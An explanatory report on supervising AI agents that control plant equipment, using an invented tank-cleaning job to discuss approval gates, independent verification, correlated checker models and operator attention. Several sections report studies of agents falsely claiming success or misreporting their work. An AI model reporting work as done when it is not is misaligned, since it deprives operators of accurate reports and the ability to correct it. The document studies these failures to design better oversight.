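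| Way back | Below 75 °C, return to 72 °C. Above it, someone has to scrub the tank | The grading table |
| If you refuse | The wash continues at 72 °C | The approved plan |
| Expiry | 11:17, or at once if the level or flow leaves its range | The gate |
| Choices | "Raise to 80 °C", "Keep 72 °C", "Choose another temperature" | The gate |

The last column matters as much as the others. If the agent wrote the whole screen, a mistake it made about the tank would appear in both the command and the explanation, and the two would seem to confirm each other. The agent should fill in only its reason, which should be labeled as the agent's.

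The live readings must include circulation and liquid level as well as temperature. If the liquid has stopped circulating, the layer next to the heater gets much hotter than the thermometer shows, and if the level has dropped, the same heater warms the remaining liquid faster. The screen should also show how old the readings are, because a frozen display looks the same as one with steady readings.

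The buttons name the results instead of offering "yes" and "no". *Bay control REC650 2.2*, a manual for a controller in electrical substations, shows a confirmation box with "Ok" and "Cancel". Those labels may be enough for a breaker, which either opens or closes, but here "Cancel" could mean cancelling the change, the heating or the whole wash.

The gate needs two time limits. One covers the wait for an answer, which is five minutes on this screen. The other covers the delay between the answer and the command, and can be as short as 30 seconds, because the operator has just looked at the readings. Once either limit has passed, the command can't run without a new request. (The equipment also needs a fallback for when nobody answers.)

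This layout follows from the ways a request can mislead, and it has not been tested with operators. A fuller screen takes longer to read, and it won't help someone who approves everything out of habit. Factories designing such screens can draw on NUREG-0700, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for reviewing control-room displays, on-screen controls, computer-based procedures and automation systems.

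### One approval for many actions

Asking a person to approve every action makes little sense when an agent repeats nearly the same action thirty times. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry laboratory in Toronto where one approval covers a whole campaign of measurements. The agent was looking for the best way to make a dye. It chose samples from a plate of 28 small wells and had an instrument inject them and identify the molecules.

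Before the campaign, the researcher approved its goal, the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells the agent could use. A separate switch allowed the agent to act, and an emergency stop overrode both the approval and the switch. Once the campaign was approved and the switch was on, the agent could choose and submit measurements without asking. The researcher's longest gap between messages was almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

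Software still checked that each request was within the approved limits, that the sample existed and that the instrument was free. It refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including an injection that the agent requested before the researcher had switched on its permission to act.

About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the database, bypassing the approval procedure. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their system. The change was legitimate, and the campaign used only 20 injections. But if someone can edit the limits outside the gate, its protection depends on how secure the database is.

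Another 12 injections, 11 of them made before the approval, did not count towards the limit, so the instrument made 32 in all. This hardly matters for an extra chemical sample, but a limit on caustic would have to include every litre that enters the tank, whoever adds it.

Suppose the tank's agent may top up the caustic when a probe shows the solution is too weak. An approval for "additions of up to 5 litres" would let it add 200 litres in 40 portions. A safer approval would allow at most four additions of up to 5 litres each, before 10:45, while the food line is shut. It should also require the agent to stop and ask if two additions leave the reading unchanged, because the probe may have failed.

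Human tokens in the trapped-ion system can carry a quota, so that one approval allows a set number of uses. The tokens remain valid across sessions until someone revokes them or the quota runs out. If an operator approved ten uses on Monday, six might still be available on Thursday to an agent working under a different operator who didn't know about them. At a plant with several shifts, unused permissions should expire at the end of each shift.

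A shared approval suits actions for which the operator would give the same answer every time, such as thirty injections of the same volume. It doesn't suit draining three tanks, even if the commands look alike, because each tank may hold something different.

### Who may approve

The person who approves a command should be responsible for the equipment it affects, and may not be the person who gave the agent the task. In the tank job, a production planner may ask for a clean tank by two o'clock, but the operator on shift has to approve the caustic. The approval at step 1 should come from whoever has just looked inside the tank, because a manager who answers the request by phone from another building can confirm only that the screen looks normal.

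Grid operators make a similar division. In *As-Build Equipment Installation/Commissioning*, a description of how staff bring a new circuit breaker into service, a substation engineer chooses the breaker's settings. The system operator, who is also responsible for the safety of the public and the field crews, carries out the select-before-operate sequence. At a plant with agents, the person who approves a command would not be able to raise its limit in the same moment, whereas the researcher in Toronto could do both.

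Approving changes to shared equipment needs more care. Every beamline at the Advanced Photon Source depends on the same accelerator, so a scientist at one beamline shouldn't be able to approve a change to the accelerator for everyone. Du and colleagues suggest that a beamline's agent could run diagnostic checks on the accelerator without being allowed to change its settings.

A second agent may check a request and point out problems, but its approval shouldn't release the command, because that agent could share the first agent's mistaken readings and can't take responsibility for the result.

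The record should name both the approver and the agent. IEC 61850 commands contain a field that distinguishes an operator's command from an automatic one, and an agent's commands should keep the automatic label even after a person has approved them. Otherwise, the action will appear in the log as the operator's idea. The standard's other identification field might not identify a person. By default, WinCC OA fills it with the computer name, project name and driver number, so the gate has to record the approver's name itself.

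Someone at the equipment may also need to overrule an approval from the control room. The devices that Software Toolbox describes can have a local-control switch, and they refuse remote commands while it is set to local. A mechanic about to open the tank's hatch could first set such a switch to local, and the gate could not then release the caustic even with a valid approval.

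## Independent verification that a step has worked

Even if a confirmation gate releases the command that the operator approved, the valve can stick, so someone has to find out what the equipment did before the next step begins. If step 3 of the invented cleaning job had left 300 litres in the tank, the heater would take about 12 minutes instead of 38 to reach 75 °C, the temperature at which today's residue burns on. The operator would then have far less time to act on the notice for step 6.

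The table ranks the evidence that the tank is full, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence (invented example) | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports "tank filled" | What the agent concluded | The agent may have concluded it from having sent the command |
| The control system reports that the water valve opened and shut | The command reached the control system | The valve stuck, or the water main was off |
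| A level sensor reads 1,000 litres | The result, as one instrument measures it | The sensor has drifted or belongs to another tank |
| A float switch, which works differently, also shows a full tank | The result, as two unlike instruments measure it | Both have failed, which rarely happens for the same reason |
| A person reads the gauge glass on the tank | The result, seen directly | The person goes to the wrong tank, or sees what the screen led them to expect |

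The order depends a little on the step. For step 5, a probe is better than a person because nobody can see how strong a caustic solution is. For step 1, none of the instruments in the tank can substitute for looking inside it.

### What an agent's report is worth

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with physical results in simulation. Agents wrote programs to control a two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking objects or handing them over, with three attempts at each. An agent could end an attempt by declaring success or failure. A hidden program then judged the outcome, usually from the final state of the objects, and the agent never saw the verdict.

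| Agent | Failed attempts | Failed attempts that the agent called a success | Share of all success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 3 (15%) | 3 of 57 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own harness | 38 | 13 (34%) | 13 of 49 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code harness | 41 | 11 (27%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |

These are current models, but the numbers are small and the robot was simulated. The tasks were also hard for the agents, and an agent that rarely fails has fewer chances to make a false claim. The middle column is the one that matters for verification because it covers the cases where the operator most needs an accurate report.

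The failures also show why the check has to measure whether the step achieved its purpose. In 122 of the 491 failed attempts across all nine configurations tested, the arm reached the right area but did not complete that part of the task, or completed it and then lost the result. Checking only that the arm had reached its target position would have missed these failures.

Software agents make similar claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines false success as an agent claiming completion when the state of the system contradicts it. On a benchmark of everyday apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that announce when they have finished. Some of those agents had read the system's state but changed nothing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found 56 claims in which a coding agent treated a completed step or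 a limited test as proof of a further result. The equivalent for the tank would be reporting it clean because the pump ran for 30 minutes.

Agents can also fail to recognize that a step has worked. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), one model reached the goal in 399 simulated runs but failed to report it in 201 of them, and usually kept moving around instead. An agent with this fault may, for example, keep filling a tank that is already full.

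### The indicator light at Three Mile Island

The control system's reply may describe only the command, not what the equipment did, even though it seems more trustworthy than an agent's statement because no language model wrote it. The best-known example comes from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) investigated.

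When the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened as designed. When the pressure fell again, the valve failed to close, and cooling water kept escaping. The President's Commission found that the control room light for this valve showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The plant had added the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, and the light then helped to hide the same failure when it happened again.

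According to btw.media, operators stopped the leak about two hours and 22 minutes after it began by closing a second valve further along the pipe. During the leak, the drain pipe was hotter than normal, a sump was filling, and the pressure of the cooling water was falling. These signs were indirect, but they came from the water itself, so they were better evidence than the light. The Commission blamed the confusion on poor training and several wrong decisions by the staff, as well as the light.

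An agent can also mistake a success code for proof that a step has worked. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. The researchers' software sent back a forged success message, and the agent declared the job finished without opening the order to check its status. For equipment, engineers can prevent this by having the tool server label each reply "command sent", "command accepted" or "result measured", and by treating a step as complete only when the reply is labelled "result measured".

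### How nuclear operators keep the checker separate

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) sets out how staff at the department's nuclear and other facilities should check each other's work. It defines independent verification as a separate, qualified person checking that an operation or a component's position meets set criteria. The checker needs training in the system and in the checking techniques, as operating experience alone isn't enough.

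The guide recommends keeping the two people apart in time and distance. A checker who watches a colleague read the procedure, find the label and turn the valve will assume that the colleague did it right, and may not notice a misread label. A checker who arrives later and works through the same procedure alone, using the same written criteria but without knowing the colleague's conclusions, is likely to find the mistake.

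Some steps can't be usefully checked afterwards. If a cover's bolts must be tightened in a certain order, the finished cover won't show whether they were. An operator may set a partly open valve by closing it and counting the turns as it reopens, and a checker who repeated this would lose the original setting. A wrongly placed electrical connection can shut down critical equipment at once. For these steps, the guide recommends concurrent dual verification, in which two people identify the component separately and agree on the action, then one performs it while the other watches. In the tank job, this method suits the draining in step 8, because a later check would come too late to keep the caustic out of the wrong drain.

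Independent verification takes time, so the guide reserves it for equipment that matters to safety, health, the environment or the facility's main purpose. It applies mainly when staff take such equipment out of service, return it to service or modify it temporarily. A component may be exempt if a wrong position would make no difference or would be immediately obvious, but position lights alone are not enough to exempt a valve.

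The guide also cautions against relying on other remote evidence. Flow through a pipe does not prove that a valve is fully open, and voltage on a circuit does not prove that a particular breaker is closed if a second supply can feed the same circuit. Some faulty indicators have gone unnoticed for a long time. The guide therefore recommends a physical check on the spot over remote evidence, combined with a second technique where possible. To check a hand-operated valve, the checker tries to turn it further shut. A closed valve won't move, but an open one will move slightly, and the checker then returns it to its original position. The checker never opens a closed valve to test it, because even a small opening could release hazardous material.

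The guide requires a checker who finds a discrepancy to stop and tell a supervisor rather than correct it, because the checker may be the one who is wrong. This rule is particularly useful for agents. If a checking program finds 900 litres in the tank and adds another 100, it has taken a new step that nobody has verified, and it may have hidden a leak. A program that verifies steps should therefore have permission to read from the equipment but not to write to it.

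### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

According to the guide, two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. The value of a check depends on how independent their errors are. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives formulas for the chance that a person fails at a task when the person before them has failed at a related one.

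Let N be the chance that a checker working alone misses an error. Now suppose that in a share a of cases the checker simply repeats the first person's mistake, and in the rest works as if alone. The chance of missing the error is then

a + (1 − a) × N

The handbook has five levels of dependence, each with its own value of a. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five formulas are cases of this formula. The last column below assumes 10,000 steps, of which the first person gets 1%, or 100, wrong.

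| Dependence | a | Chance of missing the error | Result when N is 1% | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | N | 1% | 1 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19N) / 20 | about 6% | 6 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6N) / 7 | about 15% | 15 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + N) / 2 | about 50% | 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100 |

At high dependence, a checker who would miss 1% of errors when working alone misses 50.5%. Switching to a checker who would miss only 0.1% alone barely helps, because the miss rate is still 50.05%. Keeping the first checker but reducing the dependence to low cuts the miss rate to 6%.

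Analysts choose a level of dependence based on how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. In the tank job, dependence rises if the same person sets and checks the valves, if the checker follows a minute later, or if both people rely on the same wrong drawing. With a newer NRC model from 2021, analysts also consider how the first failure changes the circumstances of the second action. For instance, a colleague's message that the valves are ready may prompt the production planner to call, so the checker has to hurry.

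The percentages are less exact than they look. Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a basis for the values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park also made a first attempt to estimate a, using data from students who started up a simulated reactor. For the eight pairs of actions they list, a ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed. The same student performed both actions, so these figures do not describe a check by a second person. The formulas are much more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting an accident rate.

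### Double checks in a children's hospital

Hospitals have used two-person checks for decades and offer some of the best data on whether staff keep such checks independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) studied 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers followed the nurses and recorded each dose and how it was checked. A reviewer who didn't know about the checks then compared the doses with the patients' records.

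Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses. The policy explained at length that the nurses should not tell each other what to expect, and included a flow chart. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these doses, or 1.0%. For 92.5%, they did a primed check, in which one nurse gave the other information such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5% had no check or an incomplete one.

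| | Errors per 100 doses with a double check | Errors per 100 doses without | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Check optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

(The error rates are high because they include departures from preparation instructions and hospital policy as well as wrong drugs and doses.)

An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less common with a check, after adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances. For required checks, the interval includes 1, so the study found no clear benefit. The checks did not clearly reduce the potential severity of errors either. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours a day and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

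Nurses checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy made checking optional. Errors were less frequent and less severe for the checked doses, even though only seven of the checks were independent. Perhaps a check helps more when a nurse has a reason to ask for one. Less experienced nurses asked more often, and so did nurses who weren't multitasking.

The checks weren't randomly assigned, however, which limits what either result can prove. Nurses who asked for an optional check may have been more careful anyway. Nurses may also have skipped required checks on doses that looked easy, which would hide a real benefit. The presence of observers may have made everyone more careful. Above all, independent checks were so rare that the study can't show whether they work.

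One randomized trial by Douglass and colleagues is more favourable to checking. Pairs of nurses worked through a simulated emergency with planted errors, and 7 of the 21 pairs told to double-check found the errors, compared with 2 of the 22 told to single-check. The difference is encouraging, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

The hospital results suggest that the wording of a request can influence the check on the tank. A checker who reads "Both valves are shut, please confirm" already knows what they are expected to find. It would be better to send the checker to tank 2 with a form that asks for the position of each valve and leaves the answers blank. Software can then compare the form with the plan. The operator at a confirmation gate has to know what the command is, so the approval screen can't hide the agent's intention in the same way. That is a good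 reason not to count the approval as verification that the step worked.

### A second AI model as the checker

A second model can check the agent's results at any time and without fatigue. But like a second person, it can make the same mistakes as the agent if it relies on the same inputs, has had similar training or has been given the agent's conclusion.

Shared sensors cause the worst dependence. If both models read a faulty level sensor that shows a full tank, both will report a full tank, however different the models are. In the RISE sawmill test, adding another model that read the same drifting humidity sensor would not have helped. Shared inputs can also undermine checks on calculations. Before a nuclear reactor starts up, staff calculate where its control rods should be when the chain reaction becomes self-sustaining. The U.S. Department of Energy ordered two independent calculations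 after at least two incidents in which errors went unnoticed until startup was under way. If a computer program does the arithmetic, two people must determine its inputs independently.

Even with good inputs, models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

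Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models that judged which of two responses was better. They convert the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 and were together equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from three different companies.

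This correlation, ρ, can replace a in the handbook's formula. If two checkers have the same error rate N, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is ρ + (1 − ρ) × N. A correlation of 0.56 is therefore slightly worse than "high dependence". The three models were wrong about 8% of the time, so when one erred, another would have erred on the same item in about 60% of cases. Judging written responses is different from reading a gauge, so the 60% figure can't be assumed to hold in a plant, but it does show that agreement among three models may be little better than one model's judgment.

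Choosing a different supplier does not reliably solve this problem. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between models from one company. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which two copies of one model worked on the same missions, one handing over to the other. On 90% of the missions where either copy failed, both did. Using a different model reduced this overlap, but changing only the vendor did not. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between leading models and small ones was much lower, at 0.07. However, the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a plant that used one as a checker would have to deal with many false alarms.

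IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, requires independent checkers to be separate from the developers technically, managerially and financially. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that two organizations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. It argues that engineers should measure how often two particular systems fail together instead of inferring independence from an organization chart.

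### When a second model does help

A second model can still be useful. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation and had several models review them. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer.

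Using a checker model from another company does not always help. In *RubricRefine* (2026), an agent based on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 86.1% of tasks when a Claude model checked its work and 85.2% when GPT-4.1 did, a difference that chance could easily explain. The information given to the checker may matter more. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can usefully check its own work if it receives different information, focuses on one claim and gathers fresh evidence.

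Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Verification Mirage* that the wording of the task matters too. They tested six small models that answered questions about medical images. When the models checked answers in a new session, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. Hiding the proposed answer helped little, because a model that solved the problem again repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

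The researchers got better results with a narrower question. They had the model name a visible feature that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival one. A fresh session then looked for that feature without seeing either answer, and what it found determined which answer was kept. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points more than the best method that only hid the answer. The result may not carry over to larger models, or to gauges, which are easier to read than medical scans.

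If the factory points a camera at the tank, it should ask a second model "At which mark on the gauge glass does the liquid end?" rather than "Is the tank full, as the agent reports?" Ordinary software should then compare the answer with the plan. The second model should not see the agent's log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that AI judges treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as signs of success, regardless of the outcome.

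A camera used like this adds a new measurement, whereas a model that only rereads the agent's data can at most find a mistake in the agent's reasoning. Such a model can still be useful, for example by noticing that the tank filled in 12 minutes when 1,000 litres should take 20. But if it agrees with the agent, its agreement is no better evidence of the water level than the sensor reading they both relied on.

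### Which reading shows that the tank is full

The hypothetical tank has three instruments that could show whether it holds enough liquid before heating starts. A flow meter measures how many litres enter through the water pipe. A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank measures the weight of the liquid above it, and the controller converts this into litres. A float switch in the tank wall rises when the liquid reaches the 950-litre mark, the lower limit in the approved plan.

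In every row of the next table, the agent reports "tank filled" and the control system shows that the water valve opened for 20 minutes and shut.

| What is wrong (invented example) | Water in the tank | Flow meter | Pressure sensor | Float switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 litres | 1,000 | 1,000 | Up |
| The flow meter reads 10% too high | 909 litres | 1,000 | 909 | Down |
| The drain valve leaks 5 litres a minute | 900 litres | 1,000 | 900 | Down |
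| The drain valve leaks, and the pressure sensor reads 100 litres too high | 900 litres | 1,000 | 1,000 | Down |
| The drain valve leaks, and the float has jammed | 900 litres | 1,000 | 900 | Up |

The flow meter reads 1,000 in all five rows because it measures what went into the tank, not what is still there. The pressure sensor gives the best single reading, but it fails in the fourth row, and the float switch fails in the fifth. The step should count as complete only when the pressure sensor reads between 950 and 1,050 litres and the float is up.

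The history of the pressure reading is nearly as useful as another instrument. The reading should be zero in step 1, when a person has looked inside and seen that the tank is empty. Checking this would expose the 100-litre error before any water comes in. The reading should then rise by about 50 litres a minute, matching the flow meter. It would not rise if the sensor were stuck, or if a sensor on another tank were connected to the channel by mistake. After the water valve shuts, the level should hold steady for five minutes. A leak of 5 litres a minute would lower it by 25 litres in that time.

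The check should use a different float switch from the one that the heater's interlock uses to detect low liquid. Otherwise, a single jammed float could both produce a false pass and disable the interlock.

The software should repeat the check just before heating, because by then the pump has pushed some water into the pipes and the agent has added 20 litres of caustic. If the instruments disagree, the heater stays off and the agent adds no water. The operator goes to the tank and writes down the level in the gauge glass before looking at the screen.

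## How much a human supervisor can catch

The confirmation gate at step 5 of the invented cleaning job can show the operator the right command and readings, but the operator still has to notice when something is wrong. The earlier tank calculations compared an operator who catches 90% of harmful requests with one who catches 14%. A large experiment published in August 2026 found a result close to 14%.

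### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares users' answers with the decisions of auto mode, a classifier that allows or blocks commands.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester answered.

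The testers caught the command in 13.6% of sessions, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

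Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who worked fast and read little from the start.

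The experiment has other limits. It tested software commands, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Someone who knows a test environment is disposable may reasonably click through a prompt that would alarm them at work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product that performed better and published the figures in the announcement that made that product the default.

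Some differences from the experiment favour the tank's operator, who answers three requests per wash rather than fifty and may get burned if the answer is wrong. But the experiment's planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a request for 80 °C looks ordinary unless the operator remembers the note about residue. The tank's catch rate therefore can't be taken from the experiment, but the result is a strong reason not to assume 90%. In the earlier figures for draining the tank, the expected loss without a check was 100 euros a run. An operator who caught 17% of harmful requests would reduce that to 83 euros, and one who caught 5% would reduce it to 95.

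### Refusals in everyday use

Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This low rate doesn't prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew which commands should have been refused.

Users refuse 39% of the plans the agent presents. That suggests they give plans more thought, although people also refuse plans because they prefer a different approach. Anthropic did not plant dangerous plans, so nobody can calculate from these data how often users catch them.

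Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that switches off permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a prompt to run a script doesn't show what the script will delete.

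Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. In a factory, 200 approvals in a row do not prove that the agent was right 200 times.

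According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. In the tank job, this way of supervising would suit the slow heating in step 6. At step 5, caustic can burn someone within seconds of the valve opening, so an interruption would come too late.

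### Why people miss a reliable machine's errors

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also automate the easy parts and leave the operator with those they could not automate. The operator has to take over when something unusual happens, after long periods with little chance to practise.

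Attention declines even when the task is simple. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report each double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

Rare errors are harder to spot than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. In the tank example, one drain request in 500 is harmful. If the tank is washed once on each of 250 working days a year, the operator would see a harmful request about once every two years.

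Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice in place of one's own judgment. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a systematic review, pooled studies of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% compared with no advice (95% interval 11% to 44%). This is relevant to a confirmation gate because the operator can see from every request which answer the agent expects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision before forming their own.

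Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found that higher degrees of automation helped people in routine operation but left them less able to cope when the automation failed. The losses were greatest when the automation moved from presenting information to choosing what to do, as a planning agent does.

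Operators' skills also fade. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) reviewed 53 articles in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* and found that performance dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, enough to move an average person to roughly the bottom tenth of the original group. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, so an operator may remember how to turn a valve but forget how to decide which one needs turning.

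Doctors may lose skill within months of starting to use AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or the doctors' workloads may explain some of the drop.

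*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work by Tang and colleagues on people supervising agents that operate graphical interfaces. Supervision helped people avoid manipulative screens, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental workload. An operator who closely follows the agent's cursor may miss an alarm for another tank.

### How many agents one person can run

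Even an alert operator has limited time. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many robots one person can run, a number they call fan-out. If a machine can be left alone for N minutes and then needs a person for I minutes, then

fan-out = (N + I) / I

Suppose each cleaning agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the operator's time. The fan-out, or the number of tanks one operator can supervise, is 30 / 3 = 10. The operator's time has to include recalling what is happening in that tank as well as answering. If recalling it adds a minute, the fan-out falls to 31 / 4, or just under 8.

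Fan-out is an upper limit, because it assumes that each agent asks for help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Ten tanks would make 20 requests an hour and take up all 60 minutes. In practice requests bunch together, so some wait while at other times the operator has nothing to do. If requests arrive at random and take a varying time to answer, the average wait before the operator starts on one is

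wait = S × u / (1 − u)

where S is the average time to answer and u is the share of the operator's time that the requests take up. The table uses an S of 3 minutes. The last column assumes that every request stays in the queue until someone answers it.

| Requests an hour (invented example) | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1 minute | 7% |
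| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 22% |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 49% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 76% |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 87% |

Going from 10 requests an hour to 15 triples the wait, even though the operator is still free for 15 minutes of each hour. A manager who sees that free time may be tempted to assign the operator another tank. With only a few tanks, the waits would be somewhat shorter, because an agent waiting for an answer doesn't send more requests, but they would still grow faster than the number of requests.

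At 15 requests an hour, about half would wait longer than the five-minute limit at the tank's confirmation gate and expire before the operator looked at them. Under HiveMQ's default for its supervised lane, the agent would carry out an action if the operator didn't answer in time.

The time each answer takes matters just as much. If a more careful reading takes 4 minutes instead of 3, 15 requests an hour take up all of the operator's time and the queue keeps growing. The operator can catch up only by reading less carefully, so a factory that wants careful answers has to leave its operators a lot of apparently idle time.

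### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Driverless taxi companies have many vehicles for each human supervisor. A vehicle can send a question to a remote worker when its software is uncertain how to proceed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 such workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Some of those vehicles are parked or charging, so fewer than 43 are on the road per worker. The fleet has since grown to 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*, but the staff count is from February and may also have changed.

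The Chinese company WeRide had 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and Pony AI, also Chinese, had 20, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), which cites a newsletter's account of the companies' earnings calls. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide had three vehicles per operator, so a single company's ratio can evidently vary more than tenfold between places.

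These ratios are poor guides for a factory. Waymo's workers answer questions and do not watch the vehicles continuously, so the ratios don't measure how many errors a person could notice unprompted. Answering a vehicle's question also takes much less time than checking the readings before adding caustic. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its workers answer a vehicle's request within seconds on average, and that vehicles resolve the vast majority of their questions before an answer arrives. If each answer took 20 seconds of a worker's time, one worker could in theory serve 43 vehicles that each asked a question about every 14 minutes.

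Nobody outside the companies knows how often their vehicles send requests for human help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

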